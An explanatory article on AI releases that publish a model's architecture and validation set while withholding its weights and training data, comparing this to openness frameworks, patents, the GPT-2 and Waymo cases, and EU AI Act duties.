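# Publishing an AI model's architecture and validation set while withholding its weights

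## What is published and what is withheld

In a hybrid release, the developer publishes an AI model's architecture (its structure) and a validation set, which is a collection of examples with known answers for measuring how well the model does. The developer withholds the weights, which are the numbers the model acquired in training, and the training data, which are the examples those numbers came from. Outsiders can study the model's design and the examples behind its published score, but they cannot run the model with these alone.

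*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) describes a similar case, in which academics announce a new architecture, keep the weights private and report a high score on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. Readers cannot check that the model performs as described.

### Architecture and weights

Nearly all current AI models are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function that takes in numbers, combines them with other numbers stored in the model through a fixed pattern of arithmetic, and outputs new numbers. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), a textbook, writes this function as f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ (theta) is the whole list of stored numbers. The architecture fixes the pattern of arithmetic, so it defines a family of possible functions, one for each choice of θ. The weights are the stored numbers themselves,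 and their values determine which function in that family the model computes.

A tiny case makes this concrete. Suppose a hospital wants a risk score from three measurements of a patient: age, temperature and pulse. Its network has 3 inputs, 4 "hidden units" that each combine the inputs in their own way, and 1 output. Each hidden unit j computes

h_j = σ(w_j1·x₁ + w_j2·x₂ + w_j3·x₃ + b_j)

and the output combines the four results:

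f(x; θ) = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + a₃h₃ + a₄h₄ + c

The symbol σ stands for a fixed function that is part of the architecture. A common choice replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Everything else on the right-hand side, apart from the inputs and the h's computed from them, is a learned number. There are 12 w's, 4 b's, 4 a's and one c, for a total of 21. *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (2024) gives the general rule, which is to multiply each layer's width by the width of the layer before it, then add the layer's own width to count its biases, the constants added in that layer. Here that is (4 × 3 + 4) + (1 × 4 + 1) = 21. Strictly, only the multipliers are weights, but the word commonly covers the biases too.

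Small details change the count. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (Ye, 2026) shows the same 3-4-1 network without the final constant c, so its version has 20 learned numbers.

The published architecture of the hospital's network shows that it holds 21 numbers and where each one goes, but not their values, which determine how the network scores a patient. Suppose training had set w₁₁ and a₁ to 1 and the other 19 numbers to 0. The network would then return the patient's age value, regardless of the other inputs. If training had instead set w₁₃ and a₁ to 1 and the rest to 0, it would return the pulse value. A patient with an age value of 0.2 and a pulse value of 0.9 would score 0.2 on the first network and 0.9 on the second, even though both have the same architecture.

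*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) also points out that different lists of numbers can give the same function. The four hidden units in the hospital's network can be put in any of 24 orders without changing the outputs, as long as each unit keeps its own numbers. Someone who worked out exactly how the model behaves would therefore still not know which list is in the developer's file.

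Real models differ from this one mainly in scale and in the variety of their parts. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed the definitions in regulations, standards and academic papers. They proposed that a model consists of its architecture and its trained parameters, and that a system is a model plus further components such as an interface. Under these definitions, a hybrid release does not publish a model, because it includes the architecture but not the trained parameters.

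### Training data, validation set and test set

The values of the weights come from training. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes the process in two steps. The developer first settles the architecture, including choices such as the number of layers, and then looks for good values of the parameters. The training data for this search are pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ is an input and yᵢ its label, the answer the model ought to give. A loss function L measures how far an output falls from its label. Training tries to make the average loss over all m training examples small:

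R(θ) = (1/m) · [L(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + L(f(x_m; θ), y_m)]

The training program typically starts from random values of θ and adjusts them in many small steps to produce a final list of values, θ*. Another run could produce a different list that scores equally well, a problem called underspecification.

A model can reach a low average loss on its training data by memorizing the examples, so developers also measure it on examples held back from training. They use one kind of held-back set, the validation set, during development, for instance to decide whether four hidden units work better than eight, or when to stop training. Each such decision favours models that suit those particular examples, which inflates the validation score. Developers use the other kind, the test set, after making these choices, to get an unbiased estimate of performance. Many authors swap the two names or use one for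 both, so readers cannot tell from a published file's label alone how the developer used the examples.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) notes that a person with the training data, the architecture and the training code can train the model again. Test data can be used to evaluate a retrained model and, to a lesser extent, to train one, since there is usually much less test data than training data. A published validation set could be used in the same ways, but for training it would normally be a poor substitute for the data the developer kept.

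Preprocessing is every step that turns a raw example into the numbers x that the model takes as input. If the hospital trained its network on temperatures in Celsius, an outsider who enters a fever as 102 Fahrenheit instead of 39 Celsius gets a meaningless score, even with the right weights. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for classifying releases by what they contain, lists preprocessing code separately from both the architecture and the data.

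### What access to a validation set can mean

*AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* (2024) distinguishes the "aspect" of a model that a developer shares from the "access style", which is how people get to use it. A validation set described as "available" could be offered in at least four quite different access styles.

Suppose the hospital's validation set holds 1,000 patient records, and the developer reports that the model classified 920 of them correctly.

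If the developer lets people download the validation inputs and labels, they can count how many elderly patients the set includes, look for wrong labels, and test their own models on it. They still cannot run the developer's model, because computing its output f(x; θ*) requires the weights θ*, which are withheld, as well as the architecture and an input x. They also cannot infer the model's answers from the labels, which record only the correct answers.

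The developer may instead let people view the records under an agreement that limits copying and sharing. For medical records, that may be the most a developer can lawfully offer. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists other partly open arrangements for training datasets, including tools that return only statistics about the data and disclosure through legal requests or court proceedings. A developer could use the same arrangements for a validation set.

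A developer can instead keep the labels and run a scoring server, where outsiders submit their own models' predictions and get back a score. This helps keep the labels out of other models' training data. Outsiders learn how well their own models perform, but nothing new about the model whose weights are withheld.

In the most informative arrangement, the developer also publishes the model's answer to each of the 1,000 records. Readers can then confirm that 920 answers are correct and examine the 80 failures. If 60 of those failures involve patients over eighty, that is a serious finding that the overall score doesn't show. *The Model Openness Framework* treats evaluation data and evaluation results as separate components, and asks for the raw outputs as well as the summary figures. However, the outputs come from the developer, so readers have to trust that the withheld weights produced them.

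### The hybrid release beside other releases

There are also different levels of access to the trained model. Query access, or black-box access, lets people send inputs to the model and see its outputs. Weight access lets them run the model themselves and inspect every number in it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares query access to crash-testing a car, and weight access to crash-testing it and also being free to examine every component. A hybrid release on its own gives neither, though a developer can add query access to it.

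The table sets the hybrid release beside three more familiar kinds. It shows the typical case, and individual releases vary.

| Release | Architecture | Weights | Training data | Validation set | Can outsiders run new inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid release | Public | Secret | Secret | Public | Only if the developer adds query access |
| Open-weight release | Public | Public | Secret | Varies | Yes, on their own hardware |
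| Query-only service | Often secret | Secret | Secret | Usually secret | Yes, through the developer's servers |
| Fully open release | Public | Public | Public | Public | Yes, on their own hardware |

An advantage of query-only access is that users interact with the deployed model, whereas a hybrid release may describe a model that differs from the one in use. However, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues warn that an interface can hide extra layers, such as content filters, and that the model behind it can change without notice.

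### Why a single line from closed to open does not fit

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) looked at generative AI systems announced between 2018 and 2022 and sorted the release options into six levels, from most closed to most open. The first is fully closed systems, such as DeepMind's language model Gopher. The second is gradual or staged release, as when OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019. The third is hosted access, where people use the model through the developer's own interface, as with the image generator Midjourney. The fourth is access through an API, which lets other software connect to the model, and OpenAI first offered GPT-3 this way. The fifth is downloadable systems, and the sixth is fully open systems such as BLOOM, which a community of over 1,000 researchers built in public.

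A hybrid release has no good place on the gradient, though the gradient was an improvement on asking whether a model is "open". The release belongs at the bottom if judged by whether outsiders can use the model. But Solaiman defines a fully closed system as one whose aspects and components are all inaccessible from outside, and here two important components are public. The next levels up, hosted and API access, do not fit either, because they let outsiders use the model, which the hybrid release does not, and need not come with any other component. Solaiman recognized the general problem, writing that the gradient "does not fully capture the nuance of the many components" in a system.

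Some releases can't be ranked on a single scale of openness, however many levels it has. One release is clearly more open than another if it offers everything the other does and more, as a fully open release does compared with a hybrid release. A query-only service and a hybrid release can't be ranked this way. The service lets people try new inputs, the hybrid release lets them read the architecture and the validation examples, and neither includes what the other offers. A single scale still has to rank one above the other, and the order depends on which component the person ranking them values most.

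*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) records that Google published a paper on its language model Chinchilla but gave outsiders no access to the model. OpenAI let people query GPT-4 but withheld many details of its architecture. The index often calls any release without public weights "closed", a label that covers both models and would also cover one released with its architecture and validation set but not its weights.

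In *Beyond Release*, the 2025 successor to the gradient, Solaiman and six co-authors argued that releasing a component does not by itself make it usable. They examined access along three axes: resourcing (whether people can afford to host and run it), technical usability (whether they have the tools and skill) and utility (whether it serves their purpose). They calculated that the graphics processors needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, a model with downloadable weights, would cost $200,000 or more, even at reduced numerical precision. The framework is useful for a hybrid release because it considers each component separately. It can distinguish, for example, an architecture released as working code from a diagram in a paper, which is far less usable. It is less useful for a component that is withheld entirely, since no amount of money or skill gives access to unreleased weights.

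The same paper notes that developers may withhold test sets to keep them out of other models' training data. In a hybrid release, developers instead publish evaluation examples and withhold the weights.

### No settled name and no standard

The term "hybrid release" is convenient but can mislead, because *The Model Openness Framework* uses the heading "Hybrid Releases" for a different category, projects in which some component lacks an open licence. The nearest general label is probably "partially open", but it is very broad. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) applies it to any system with some components public and others restricted, and gives the example of GPT-OSS, an OpenAI release that included weights.

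Other schemes leave this combination out. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the record of a meeting at Columbia University, lists architecture, evaluation data and weights as separate items. Those items could describe a hybrid release, but the framework covers only systems whose weights people can download.

There is no standard for what such a release should contain. Solaiman wrote in 2023 that no overarching standard or standards body existed for responsible release of any kind. In August 2026 Stanford HAI still found no consensus on what "open" means for AI, because each piece of a model "can be open or closed independently". A developer who announces a hybrid release therefore has to specify which pieces are public and in what form. For example, a reader can't tell from "validation set included" whether the withheld model's answers are included too.

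## Deciding which parts to publish

In a hybrid release, the developer decides separately whether to publish the weights, the training data and the architecture. The developer then decides how much architectural detail to give and on what terms to offer the validation set. A strong reason for withholding one part may apply only weakly to another.

### Why withhold the weights

A developer can publish withheld weights later but can't take back published ones. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that open-weight models "come with no undo button", since anyone who has the file can copy it and pass it on indefinitely. Anyone with the file can also fine-tune the model, or train it a little further on new examples. This can remove its safeguards at little cost, and even well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident. Licences offer limited protection. Özcan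 and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly forbade. They acknowledge that, as of July 2025, nobody had seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they don't take that as proof of safety.

Developers also have a financial reason to withhold the weights. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars. A competitor who obtains the weights gets the product of that training without paying for it.

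The misuse argument applies mainly to powerful general-purpose models. Nobody could do much harm with the 21 numbers in the hospital's risk model, so the hospital's only justification for withholding them would be the cost of developing the model or a wish to sell it.

Withholding the weights prevents outside auditors from running the stronger tests that weight access would allow. Keeping the weights secret also takes work. Solaiman records that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after Stability AI first let people use it on a hosted service.

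### Why withhold the training data

The most direct evidence on training data comes from medicine. For *Accountability, Secrecy, and Innovation in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Software*, Rai, Sharma and Silcox interviewed 19 people at 12 venture capital firms and developers of software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients. All of them named training data as a key competitive advantage, and most ranked it above every other asset. They would share summary statistics, such as the patients' age range, but not the records. All but one would have refused the records even to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews such software, unless it required them for approval.

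Privacy is the easiest reason for developers to give publicly for withholding data. The concern is often real, since people can sometimes be identified from records even after their names are removed. But Rai and colleagues point out that developers can also use it as a more acceptable cover for commercial motives. Bucknall and colleagues add another motive that developers are unlikely to advertise, which is that copyright owners will find it harder to sue over a dataset that nobody outside the company can examine.

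Summary statistics are the obvious compromise and have little downside for the developer. But one academic developer told Rai and colleagues that a model may depend on subtle quirks of the hospital its data came from, which a summary might not capture.

### Is the architecture cheap to disclose?

Price and Rai (2021) argue in *Clearing Opacity Through Machine Learning* that the code for a learning algorithm gives its owner only a limited advantage, because competitors can usually find a free alternative or write their own. Well-labelled training data are much harder to replace. The reasoning about code also applies to a standard architecture, since competitors learn very little from finding out that a model is a conventional network of a conventional size.

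The reasoning fails when the architecture contains an unpublished improvement. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress, to which new architectures contribute, halves the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $80 million in computing to train today could be matched for $10 million in two years, at constant prices. A developer that achieves such a saving early has good reason to keep its method secret. Bucknall and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture but omitted GPT-4's from that model's report, citing competition.

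They also point to two improvements that the Chinese developer DeepSeek made to the transformer, the standard architecture for language models. Multi-head latent attention reduces the memory a model needs for the text it has already processed, and DeepSeekMoE uses only some parts of the network for each piece of text. The designs were clearly valuable, yet DeepSeek published them and also releases its weights, presumably because it expected to gain more from wide use of its models than it lost to imitators.

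Small companies may want to keep even the architecture secret. One small developer told Rai and colleagues that the number of layers and nodes in its network was worth hiding, including from the FDA. For the hospital's network, this would mean hiding that it has four hidden units. A competitor could find a workable number with a little trial and error, so hiding it probably protects a company less than the company thinks, at least for small networks.

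### Patents and trade secrets

A trade secret lasts only while the information stays secret, so publishing an architecture ends any trade secret in it. Until then, the owner can sue someone who steals the secret or breaks a confidentiality agreement, but not a competitor who invents the same thing independently or works it out from the product. A patent applicant, by contrast, must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it. In return, the applicant gets a time-limited right to stop others from using the invention, even after it is published.

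A developer can patent the architecture and keep the weights and training data secret. Something like this may have happened with QuantX, software that helps radiologists spot signs of breast cancer in MRI scans. The University of Chicago team behind it filed a patent application in November 2010 and published a paper in 2011 describing a neural network that used 12 features of each lesion. Rai and colleagues suggest that the filing made the team more comfortable about publishing. The patents gave no details of the learning algorithm or the trained model, so readers learned about the design from the paper. But Rai and colleagues couldn't tell whether the paper described the model the FDA later reviewed.

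Patents have not reliably supported openness. After the Supreme Court's 2012 decision in *Mayo v. Prometheus*, which restricted patents on medical diagnosis, the share of diagnostic applications that the US patent office rejected rose from 7% to 32% within a month. A 2014 decision, *Alice*, similarly restricted software patents. Both decisions made secrecy more attractive. The patents that are granted often reveal little, partly because examiners have only about 19 hours for each application.

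The patent office has since become more welcoming. In September 2025 one of its review panels ruled, in *Ex parte Desjardins*, that a method for teaching a model new tasks without losing old ones was eligible for a patent because it improved how the model itself worked. Kim (2025), in *Advance notice of change to the MPEP*, told examiners to take account of the ruling. The application must describe the improvement in enough detail for a skilled reader to recognise it. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that the office's appeal board used similar reasoning in December 2025 for a modular machine-learning architecture, but says it is unclear how the courts will reconcile the new approach with their own earlier rulings. An eligible claim can also still be rejected on other grounds. The *Desjardins* ruling left the claims rejected as obvious, according to USPTO's *PTAB designates as precedential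 an Appeals Review Panel decision*.

### How much of the architecture to publish

If the hospital decides to publish its model's architecture, the simplest option is a diagram showing that age, temperature and pulse go in and a risk score comes out. This keeps almost all of the design secret, but readers couldn't even use it to work out how many learned numbers the model has.

A full configuration would state the width of each layer, the function σ and which layers have biases. Readers could then count the 21 numbers and build an untrained copy. Publishing the configuration would take the hospital little extra work, but it would also reveal every design choice to competitors.

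Runnable code removes the remaining guesswork. If it includes preprocessing, readers can also see whether the model takes temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit. But someone has to clean up the code, and it won't run elsewhere if it depends on the developer's private software. Rai and colleagues mention a Google DeepMind team that published a model for predicting kidney injury and said its experiments relied on proprietary libraries. A developer can also publish code with parts missing, as the social network X has done with its recommendation system.

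For most hybrid releases, publishing a full configuration with working preprocessing code is probably the best use of effort. Preprocessing code is usually short, so including it adds little work.

However much detail a developer publishes, it should say which version of the model it is describing. Bucknall and colleagues note that a developer may be tempted to submit one version for evaluation and give users another. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would reveal nothing about the model's design. A dishonest developer could still mislabel a model, but identifiers prevent accidental confusion like that surrounding QuantX.

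### How to offer the validation set

Public download is the simplest arrangement and lets the most people check the examples. The main drawback is that other developers may train on them, either deliberately or by collecting them along with the rest of the web. The score of a model trained on the examples means little. The withheld model was trained before publication, so its score avoids this problem as long as the developer kept the examples out of its training data. Its later versions are still at risk, both from training on the examples and from overuse of them.

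Gated access suits sensitive records. Price and Rai describe the YODA Project at Yale University, which shares data from drug trials with researchers whose proposals pass a scientific review. Its rules prohibit using the data for commercial purposes or litigation. Similar rules for the hospital's records would protect patients' privacy but also deny access to a patient suing over a wrong score. A secure enclave might let outsiders analyse the records without seeing them.

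Someone also has to control access, and a developer that does so can favour friendly reviewers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) discusses the same problem with early access to models, and proposes that a neutral board decide who receives it. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access after an unflattering finding. Such a board would work just as well for a validation set.

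The developer can also replace the set at intervals and publish each old one when it is withdrawn from use. Fresh examples limit both overuse and leakage into training, but they can be expensive. Few developers could afford to repeat every year the process described in *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which the self-driving car company Waymo used to assemble a dataset of rare situations on the road. In a trial of the method, software searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs and kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers then kept about 30% of that. For each validation clip, trained raters chose the moment when the car had to make a decision and graded three possible paths from 0 to 10.

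Replacing the validation set also makes scores hard to compare. If the hospital's model got 92% on last year's records and a new version gets 90% on this year's, the new version may be worse or the new records may be harder. Running both versions on both sets would help tell these explanations apart, but only the developer can do that.

Waymo combined two of these arrangements. It published the raters' grades for its validation clips but withheld the grades for a separate test set, so researchers can study the validation set freely without compromising the test set.

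### How much easier imitation becomes

An architecture and a validation set don't let anyone copy a model's behaviour directly. But if the model can also be queried, an imitator can send it many inputs, record the outputs and train their own model on the pairs. Knowing the architecture saves them from guessing what kind of model to train.

For a very small model, this could be enough to copy it almost completely. The hospital's network has 21 unknown numbers, and each exact output gives one equation they must satisfy, so a few dozen well-chosen queries could in principle determine how it behaves. Price and Rai describe a 2016 experiment in which researchers collected a few thousand answers, with confidence scores, from a simple commercial model and used them to train a near-clone.

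Price and Rai thought similar success with complex models unlikely, but they relied on a 2016 magazine article, which is too old to be reassuring now. Bucknall and colleagues (2025) list two further leaks: output probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and access to its internal calculations may help someone reconstruct the model. The first leak adds no risk if the developer has already published the architecture. Bucknall and colleagues present both leaks as reasons for developers to restrict access, but don't estimate how much an imitator would save. The size of the risk for a large model therefore remains uncertain, and a developer shouldn't count on complexity for protection.

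The validation set can supply some of the input-output pairs an imitator needs. If the hospital publishes its model's exact risk score for each of 1,000 records, an imitator gets the answers to 1,000 queries, which would be ample for copying a network with 21 learned numbers. Publishing only "high risk" or "low risk" reveals much less, at most one bit per record, or 1,000 bits in all. A model with a billion weights stored at 16 bits each holds 16 billion bits, so 1,000 such labels could not determine its weights. An imitator needs only similar behaviour, not identical weights, but 1,000 answers would still be a tiny training set for a model of that size. Developers of large models can therefore publish per-example outputs with little worry about imitation, while developers of very small ones may prefer to leave out the exact scores.

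### Two releases that come close

OpenAI published some of the parts of a hybrid release for its language model GPT-2, and Waymo did the same for each of two driving models, EMMA and the simplified NaiveEMMA.

| Part | GPT-2's largest version, before November 2019 | EMMA, 2024 | NaiveEMMA, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Paper and code for generating text | Paper, but not the inside of Gemini | Paper and diagram, but not the inside of Gemini |
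| Weights | Secret | Secret | Secret |
| Training data | Secret | Partly internal to Waymo | Driving data public, Gemini's data secret |
| Evaluation examples | Other groups' public benchmarks, plus web documents from May 2019 | Public benchmarks and internal data | Public validation clips, hidden test grades |

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, whose largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company was withholding that version's weights, the dataset and the training code because it feared people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. OpenAI published a technical paper, code for generating text and a much smaller version of the model. It accepted that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss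 the risks.

In May OpenAI released the next larger GPT-2 model and gave selected partners access to the two largest. It also published about 500,000 text samples from each of the four sizes, including the two it had withheld from the public, and a collection of documents from WebText, the web pages it had gathered for GPT-2. In its announcement, OpenAI described these documents as part of the corpus used to train the model, but on its download page it said they came from WebText's test set and that the models had trained on a separate training set. Anyone using them as a validation set needed to know which was right, because a model would score too well on text it had trained on.

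By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Then two master's students at Brown University, with no previous language modelling experience, led the training of their own 1.5-billion-parameter version and released its weights. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, estimated the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing. On most datasets, their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI had reported for the original. The data was the hardest part to match, because OpenAI had said little about how it cleaned WebText. The students discarded short documents, and learned only later, from the WebText documents OpenAI had released, that the dataset included much shorter documents than theirs did. They tried several times, without success, to ask GPT-2's authors about the model and its evaluation.

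OpenAI published the withheld weights in November 2019, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at Cornell University had also found that people rated the largest version's text only slightly more credible than that of the next largest, which was already public (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10). *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) says that work with partners and evidence of beneficial uses also helped persuade the company. OpenAI never released WebText itself.

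It is hard to say whether the delay prevented any harm. There may have been little to prevent, or the delay may have given people time to prepare. But OpenAI's withholding of the weights delayed outsiders by only months, since they could rebuild the model from its description for $50,000. The same strategy would work for longer with a model that costs tens of millions of dollars to train.

**Waymo.** *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that takes in camera video, the car's recent positions and an instruction such as "turn left", and writes out the car's future positions as text. The paper explains these inputs and outputs in detail. But Waymo built EMMA on Gemini, Google's closed language model, which appears in the equations as a single function, G, so readers learn much less about the layers inside. Readers also can't assume that Waymo's cars use EMMA. The paper lists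 obstacles to using it on the road, including its inability to combine camera images with readings from radar or lidar, which measures distance with lasers.

The dataset that Xu and colleagues released a year later contains 2,037 training clips, 479 validation clips and 1,505 test clips. This is more open than a hybrid release in one respect, because the driving examples used to train NaiveEMMA are public. However, Gemini Flash, the model it was built from, is not public.

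Waymo has gained from the openness. Research teams submitted their own models to its public leaderboard, and several beat NaiveEMMA. Poutine, the best-scoring one that Xu and colleagues describe in detail, used the open-weight language model Qwen2.5 in place of Gemini. The public clips are less useful for checking Waymo's own results. Xu and colleagues report that a version of their model improved from 7.14 to 7.39 points out of 10 as they added more driving data, cameras and computation, but they measured this on an internal test set that outsiders can't see.

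## Checking the release against openness definitions and disclosure laws

Definitions of openness concern what everyone can obtain, so showing the weights to a regulator in confidence does not help a hybrid release qualify as "open". Disclosure laws, where they apply, often require a company to give an authority much more than it gives the public.

### The Open Source Initiative's definition

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a separate definition for AI in October 2024. An AI system qualifies if anyone may use it for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To make this possible, the developer must release the parameters, the code and detailed information about the training data.

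The hospital's risk model does not meet the requirement to release parameters. Its 21 learned parameters are secret, so nobody outside the hospital can score a new patient or adjust the trained model. Withholding the parameters is enough to disqualify any hybrid release.

The code requirement covers everything used to train and run the system, including preprocessing. Publishing the architecture meets only a small part of that requirement.

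The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* says that developers can meet the data requirement without releasing data they cannot share, such as private medical records, if they describe it in detail. A hospital could therefore keep its training records secret if its description would let another hospital build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records. A company that only wants to keep valuable data from competitors would have a harder time meeting the requirement, because developers must share any training data that others could freely copy and pass on.

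Publishing the validation set doesn't help the hospital qualify. A checklist from the Open Source Initiative treats evaluation data and evaluation results as optional.

The organisation doesn't certify AI systems. Volunteers who tested the definition found that five models or model families passed, including Pythia and OLMo. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed, even though their developers had published the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases and finds that none includes the data recipe the definition requires.

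FOSS Force (2025) reports that some critics consider even this definition too lax because it does not require open training data. It also reports objections that applying the term "open source" to AI at all could weaken its meaning.

If the hospital publishes the architecture as code under an approved licence, that code is still open-source software in the ordinary sense. The hospital can accurately call it "open-source architecture code", but calling the whole release an "open-source model" would be inaccurate.

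### The Model Openness Framework

*The Model Openness Framework* sorts releases into three classes. The lowest is Class III, "Open Model", and the highest is Class I, "Open Science", according to LF AI & Data's *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024). Each higher class requires everything in the class below it and more.

A hybrid release doesn't qualify even for Class III, the lowest class, because it lacks the final parameters. The hospital would still be supplying evaluation data, which becomes a separate requirement only in Class II, the middle class.

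| Part | Hybrid release | Open Source Initiative | Lowest framework class that requires it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Published, as code or a description | Required as code | Class III, as code |
| Weights | Withheld | Required | Class III |
| Training data | Withheld | Detailed information, plus any data that others may share | Class I; summary statistics from Class III |
| Training code | Varies | Required | Class II |
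| Validation examples | Published | Optional | Class II; the developer's own benchmarks from Class III |
| Model's answers to them | Varies | Optional | Class III |

The framework is still a useful guide to publishing the parts well. For example, following its requirement to release raw evaluation outputs would let readers study the 80 errors the hospital's model made.

Evaluation data must also carry an open licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. Patient records available only under a confidentiality agreement would not meet that condition, even if the agreement is sensible.

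Every release under the framework also contains a file that lists its components and the licence for each. A hybrid developer could publish the same kind of file without claiming a class, so that readers know what the release includes.

### What the transparency index asks

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators about their main models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, but the fall is hard to interpret because the set of companies changed and only nine indicators stayed exactly the same. The index covers companies that build large general-purpose models, so it wouldn't rate the hospital, but anyone can use its indicators as a checklist.

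Two of the questions concern architecture. One covers the model's basic properties, including its inputs, outputs, size and general design. The other calls for a detailed description of the architecture, which only five companies provided. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on every question about the model itself. A hybrid release with a full configuration would therefore disclose more about architecture than several of the world's largest AI developers do.

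The index has five questions on training data. Three cover its size, languages and subject areas, which a developer could disclose without releasing any of the data. The other two cover whether any third party has access and whether the description is good enough for outsiders to replicate the data. Companies averaged 15% on the five questions, and eight companies scored zero.

The developer could also choose which details to disclose based on who will use them. The European Open Source AI Index suggests that a list of sources mainly helps people check rights to the material, while a description of how the data was filtered mainly helps people replicate the dataset. The students who rebuilt GPT-2 lacked that description of the filtering.

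Twelve of the 13 companies published capability evaluations when they released their models, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to reproduce theirs. A hybrid developer could also publish its evaluation code and prompts, but outsiders would still need query access to the withheld model to check its results.

No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its evaluation data. This is a serious omission because overlap can inflate the scores. In a hybrid release, only the developer has both sets and can compare them, so the developer should publish the amount of overlap. The hospital, for example, could count how many of the 1,000 validation patients also appear in its training records and publish that number without revealing any of the records.

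Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, uses graded scores in its openness index. Disclosing the architecture earns 1 point out of 3 for methodology. A model whose weights are withheld scores 0 out of 3 for access if users can't query it, and 2 if they have full query access.

### Whether to judge each part separately

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Untangling AI Openness*, argue that asking whether an AI system is open is the wrong question. The question worked fairly well for ordinary software, because most of the value of opening a program came from one component, its source code. They divide AI into eight components, including data, source code, weights, computing power and human labour. Each component can be open to a different degree, and different organisations may control different components.

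They also deny that openness is good in itself, since publishing a component may advance one goal, such as innovation, and harm another, such as national security. They want policymakers to ask, "What is open, how open is it, and to what end?"

Under this approach, a hybrid release meets some goals of openness better than others. The architecture may help other researchers design better models. The validation set helps outsiders look for safety problems, especially if it includes the model's answers. But the release does little for people who want to control the technology they depend on, since they can't run the model without the developer's help.

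Nobel and his co-authors also worry that treating openness as all or nothing makes bans more likely. They cite SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, which they say would have imposed safety obligations that developers of the most advanced open-weight models couldn't meet, because nobody can update or recall copies of published weights. A hybrid release avoids that problem, and a rule that considers each component separately could allow such a release.

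James Landay, a director of Stanford HAI, takes the opposing view that companies have to hand over training data before outsiders can really test, reproduce or challenge their work. He describes even a model with downloadable weights as only "open distribution". His standard is Class I of the Model Openness Framework, although he would accept a thorough, auditable account of the training data in place of the data itself. Without either, researchers can't study, for example, how the data shaped a model's cultural assumptions.

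*The Model Openness Framework* uses the word "openwashing" for calling models open source when they lack important components or carry restrictive licences. A developer that called a hybrid release an "open model" would invite the same charge. Users can't run the released model, so in the respect that matters most to them, it offers less than the open-weight models Landay criticises.

Landay's argument also supports publishing the architecture. He points out that the transformer and other major advances in model design came from published research that other groups could examine and build on. A hybrid release can contribute to such progress even if it doesn't qualify as "open".

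Judging each component by its purpose is the better way to decide what a release is good for, but a poor way to label the release, because almost any release serves some purpose.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, places duties mainly on companies that put AI on the EU market or into use. A researcher who publishes an architecture and a validation set but never offers anyone the trained model probably has no duties under it, but a company that sells a service based on the hidden model may have many, regardless of what it has published.

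The Act's heaviest documentation duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions and some medical devices. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to cover the system's general logic, main design choices and architecture, where the training data came from, and how the developer selected and labelled it. The developer must also describe the validation and test data, report accuracy measures and include signed test reports.

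A hybrid release would supply some of this material, but the hospital would still have to document the training data it withheld from the public. This documentation goes to authorities, and the Act doesn't require the developer to publish it. Authorities can also demand the training, validation and test datasets, and can request source code if the other evidence is insufficient.

A developer that withholds its weights from the public may still have to disclose them to a certifier. For some systems, an independent certification body must check compliance before sale. If it can't do so by other reasonable means, it can request access to the trained model, including the relevant parameters. Confidentiality rules protect trade secrets shared this way.

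The public gets much less. Developers of most stand-alone high-risk systems must register them in an EU database and briefly describe what information the system uses and how it works. For the hospital, a few sentences about age, temperature, pulse and the resulting score might be enough, but readers couldn't use the entry to check the model's accuracy.

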